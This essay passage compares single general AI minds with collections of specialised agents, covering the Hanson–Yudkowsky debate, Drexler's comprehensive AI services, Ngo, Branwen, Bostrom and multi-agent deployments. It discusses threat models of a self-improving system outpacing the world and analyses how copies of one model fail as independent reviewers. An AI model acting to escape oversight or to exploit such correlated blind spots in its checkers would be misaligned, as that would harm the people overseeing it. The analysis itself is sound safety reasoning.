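The argument has since begun to resemble the one between Spearman and Thurstone about individuals. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed a dataset of the same size and concluded that three factors (memory, attention and reasoning), arranged in a hierarchy, fit the scores. As with individuals, though, a factor can't show whether any particular group is a single thinking system. Sets of people who never met could produce a factor if some sets contained more able people than others.

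### One system or several?

Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent fits an ant colony quite well, since the colony observes nests, acts by moving into one, and does better or worse as a result. It also fits each ant, so it can't be used to count the intelligent things in the nest.

A shared goal doesn't make a collection into one system. A thousand anglers around a lake all want to catch fish, but they are still separate individuals. Parts can also pool what they know without sharing a goal. In Hayek's example, manufacturers do this through the price of tin, although each is only trying to make money.

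A better test is whether information is integrated, meaning that what one part learns affects what the others do. The bearing-taker's reading changes the line that the plotter draws, and a scout's discovery changes where other ants go. Information about the weight of an object in an octopus's arm apparently fails the test, at least for learning. Elections are harder to classify. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) distinguish where information is from where the computation happens. In an election, the information is spread among the voters, but a central commission counts the votes. The voters' knowledge comes together only in the count, after each voter has reduced it to one choice.

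A system can integrate information and still act inconsistently, as the court did with its contradictory findings and as ant colonies sometimes do. In five of Robinson's six trials with the new nests close together, the colony split, and workers carried brood into both nests. We could reasonably count such a colony as two systems until it reunites. But consistent action alone isn't enough to make a group one system, because a thousand identical vending machines behave consistently without forming a larger machine.

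The extent to which a group is one system therefore depends on the task. Cutting the telephone line on Hutchins's ship would stop the team from fixing the ship's position in the usual way, even though each member would be as skilled as before, so the ability belongs to the team. A thousand independent voters, by contrast, would be just as accurate if they could not talk to one another, as long as somebody still counted the votes.

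## Will the most capable artificial systems be one general mind or many specialised ones?

Engineers may be able to merge several programs into something like one better program, which a navy can't do with its navigators. People who forecast the future of AI have therefore argued for years about whether the most capable systems will resemble a single expert or a team of specialists.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson thought that broad ability comes from many tools and a lot of detailed knowledge, which people build up across a whole economy. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into the design of minds could make one system broadly capable, and that this system might then improve itself too quickly for anyone else to keep up.

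### The inventor of the mouse

In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson imagines UberTool, a company that makes tools for making tools. It keeps its inventions secret, uses each one to develop the next, and plans to emerge only when it can outcompete most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never seemed to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

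Yudkowsky answered that it matters how quickly a system's output becomes part of an improved system. He thought this explained why human brains had overtaken other animals' brains, while Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had not overtaken anyone. The mouse makes an engineer's work a little quicker but doesn't change the engineer's brain.

The number of insights needed also affects how suddenly a capable system could arrive. Suppose k equally difficult insights turn up one after another at random times, and collecting them all takes 200 years on average. The standard deviation of the total time is then 200/√k years. If one insight is enough, the standard deviation is 200 years, and there is about a 1 in 200 chance that somebody will find it next year. If 1,000 are needed, the standard deviation is about six years, so an early surprise is very unlikely. In that case, a team with ten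 secret insights would have a lead of only 1 per cent of the work.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional larger one. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly. He expected intelligence to consist of many tools that are not fully general, and thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

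*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces fifteen of Hanson's arguments. One is that brains resemble cities, where the overall plan matters less than having many details that work. Another is that many modules contribute to each mental task, which would explain the general factor in IQ tests. Hanson cites Hampshire's disputed brain-scanning study for this. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that Hanson's sources often support his claims less strongly than his confident wording suggests.

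### Hearts and drill bits

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised subsystems, organised in five levels from code up through the senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation. He blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one elegant principle would explain everything.

His subsystems depend on one another much as organs do. The heart is specialised for supplying the body with oxygen, not for a task such as hunting. Without a heart, the whole body stops working rather than becoming slightly less efficient.

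Yudkowsky also used the eye to explain how such systems evolve. If a retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each needed one gene, and each gene occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only (1/5)⁵ of people, or 1 in 3,125, would have a complete eye. Natural selection can't favour a part that works only with four others unless the others are already common. He concluded that everyone in a species shares nearly all its complex machinery, and that the differences between individuals are a "surface froth". This is another reason not to infer the structure of the mind from differences in IQ scores.

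He thought our ancestors accumulated subsystems that were useful for other purposes until they had everything general intelligence requires. If so, a small change in the brain could have had a huge effect, as adding a lens would in an eye that had every other part. Hanson also thinks human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, but he concludes that humans got ahead mainly by sharing culture.

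Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore both think intelligence has many specialised parts, but they disagree about how separable those parts are. Hanson's economy of tools is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. If a maker of drill bits goes bankrupt, its customers buy from someone else, and a rival can improve drill bits without redesigning the drill. Yudkowsky's subsystems have to fit together inside one mind, so whoever first gets a working set could have a large advantage over people who own only some of the parts.

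### Services that make services

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested that AI could become fully general without anyone building a general mind. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a growing collection of "comprehensive AI services", each of which does a limited kind of task. The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. In workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence".

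Suppose a hospital wants a program that can recognise a rare eye disease in photographs. One service turns the request into a specification, another collects photographs, a third trains the program and a fourth tests it. The hospital receives a program that can only recognise that disease. The system as a whole can still learn new jobs, which is what Chollet means by intelligence, but this ability belongs to the development services, not the products.

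Engineers usually start with components and join them, so Drexler thinks it is misleading to imagine the result as a universal mind cut into pieces. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions has separate components for vision, planning and speech because people built those first. Engineers can test each component alone and reuse it elsewhere. They can also use several independent systems to propose a design and others to check it for faults.

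He does want to centralise learning. If a certain road hazard occurs once in a million miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year will meet it about once a century. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each cover the same distance will meet it about a hundred times a year, and engineers can use those encounters to improve the software in every car, even though each car acts separately.

### Who joins the services together?

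The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. He wrote in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that many complex tasks don't divide easily, and gave writing those comments as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's view, which came from conversations, essays and general knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would form such an impression and pass it to another that wrote essays.

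Ngo accepts that a capable system may have modules. He objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and passes to the others. Systems that learned a whole task were already beating systems people had designed piece by piece. AlphaGo also improved when DeepMind merged its two networks.

He also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If a thousand services all need language, memory and common sense, it may be cheaper to build one system that has them. Unfamiliar jobs would also require a system that combines the services. Like the dispatcher with the Russian chess letter, that system would need a broad understanding of the world, and might then be the general mind that Drexler hoped to avoid.

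Drexler replies that a single mind would need the same machinery. An all-purpose agent must have some mechanism for combining its knowledge of chemistry and law, and drawing one box around it gives "only the illusion of simplicity". His system would include an explicit coordinating service to do this. Dennett likewise objected to boxes whose jobs were as hard as the original problem.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a unified mind needs no mechanism to coordinate its parts. But the same mechanism may work much less well across narrow, human-readable interfaces than inside one network that has learned its own connections. Drexler expects direct links between distant subjects, such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek, to be sparse. Han's results on language models partly support this, since tasks in different domains shared few of their most important neurons, though more than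 expected by chance.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen criticises a different plan for avoiding autonomous AI, which is to build programs that only answer questions and leave all actions to people. He uses Amdahl's law to argue that such programs will lose to ones that act. If half the time for each financial trade is spent getting a person's approval, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. People may also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where people teamed up with programs, the people contributed a great deal at first, but by about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

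Branwen also argues that programs learn better if they can act. Suppose an engineer knows that a type of beam breaks at one of 1,000 possible loads. If she must choose all her tests in advance, she needs 999 beams to be sure of finding the breaking load. But if she can see each result before choosing the next test, she can halve the range every time and needs only ten. A system that can act can also decide not to, so Branwen thinks it should never do worse than one that can't, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

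None of this requires the system to be a single mind. One program could choose the next load and another could interpret the result, and they would only need to exchange a number and a yes or no. Drexler's services include agents of this kind. Branwen's argument counts against keeping a person in the middle of every process, but a process without one could still have separate parts.

### Many minds or a better one

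In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could surpass human thinking. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

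Bostrom thought that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three could reach the same results in the long run, but he expected them to differ in what they could do directly. A collective does best when people can divide a problem into parts and check the solutions independently. But he doubted that an office full of hack writers could match Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, and thought a quality superintelligence might solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice.

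Whether many minds can replace a better one depends on how the task combines their efforts. A hundred people who can each lift 50 kilograms can together lift five tonnes if they can all get a grip on the load, but a hundred people who can each jump 1.5 metres can't clear a two-metre bar.

Some intellectual problems are in between, because a large group can make many attempts. If each of 3,000 independent minds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If the proof needs an idea that each mind has a 1 in a billion chance of finding, the group's chance is about 1 in 330,000.

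An essay from the Foresight Institute predicts that well-organised groups of human-level minds will do about as well as a single superhuman one. It points out that evolution typically produces many small brains rather than fewer big ones when there are enough resources for either. This is weak evidence, because natural selection depends on the number of descendants, and two small-brained animals may leave more of them than one large-brained animal without being able to solve harder problems. The essay's better argument is that people think in different ways, so one person notices what another would miss. A group gets this benefit only if its members think differently.

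Bostrom also noted that a collective could become a single mind if its members became integrated enough. If they shared every memory and intermediate thought, it would be hard to say why they should still count as separate. The choice between one mind and many is therefore partly a matter of degree, as it was for Hanson and Yudkowsky.

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (December 2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that are each less than general, a possibility they call "patchwork AGI". The agents would have complementary skills and different tools. For example, one might search court records, another might simulate a bridge, and a third might hire contractors. Together they might investigate a bridge collapse and arrange the repairs, which none could do alone. People who test agents only one at a time could miss what the network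 can do.

### Thirty thousand agents

By late 2026, people could use one broadly trained language model to translate a contract, find a fault in a program and explain a medical result, jobs for which companies used to build separate programs. But companies often run these models as large numbers of agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents at a time were working on its main internal research platform.

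This supports Yudkowsky's view that one system could be broadly capable, but not his account of how to build it. In 2002 he expected designers to plan the subsystems, and he considered neural networks useful on many problems but not generally intelligent. Engineers instead applied a generic learning method to very large amounts of text, and specialised groups of neurons formed without anyone planning them.

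Hanson once agreed with a reader that the strongest evidence against him would be a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Language models are hard to judge by the second standard because the procedure for training one is fairly short, but the trained model contains billions of learned numbers. Hanson was right that broad ability needs a lot of detail, and much of that detail came from text written by millions of people. But a single training process absorbed it, so he seems less right that many separate tools are needed. His estimate of at least a century also looks much too cautious, although nobody can yet say when AI will match people at everything.

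Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over whether one system could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind is still undecided. Several companies have built broadly capable models and none has done so, which fits Hanson's expectations. But Yudkowsky's scenario depends on a system that can greatly improve its own design, and people still direct much of that work, so the evidence so far can't rule his scenario out.

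Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He later acknowledged that language models had weakened his argument that packing broad ability into one system adds needless complexity. Ngo's point about shared faculties has held up better, since the same knowledge of language serves translation, programming and law. Drexler was right about centralised learning, and companies adapt general models to narrower roles with further training and instructions. Branwen's economic prediction is also holding up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about AI risk, notes that companies are making their models act more like agents because customers want this.

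Anthropic's figure can't show whether general ability comes from the network, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest it might. Many of the 30,000 agents may be doing unrelated jobs, much as Maskelyne's calculators each worked on a different month. Even where agents cooperate, each may already be as general as the group. To test this fairly, researchers would need to give one agent the same tools, information and total computing as the group, then check whether the group could still do unfamiliar jobs that the single agent couldn't. The effort agents spend communicating could easily cancel out what they gain by working together.

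Copies of one model can split a task without splitting the ability to do it. If one copy writes code and another reviews it, either could do the other's job. You could check this by exchanging their instructions and notes. If the work goes on just as well, the specialisation was in the instructions and notes. A surgeon and a pilot could not exchange jobs this way. A copy with further training in surgery would be closer to a real specialist, because the training changes the model itself.

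Copies of one model are also less independent as checkers than Drexler's plan requires. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 faults. If two reviewers miss faults independently, both will miss only about 4. But if 15 of the 100 are faults that every copy misses, and each copy misses another 5 by chance, about 15 will get past two copies or even a thousand. Different instructions may help, as they did when Sumner told some copies of Claude to assume that the code was wrong. To find out how much, one could compare a team of copies with a team of equally capable models that different companies trained on different data, and count the faults that every member of each team misses.
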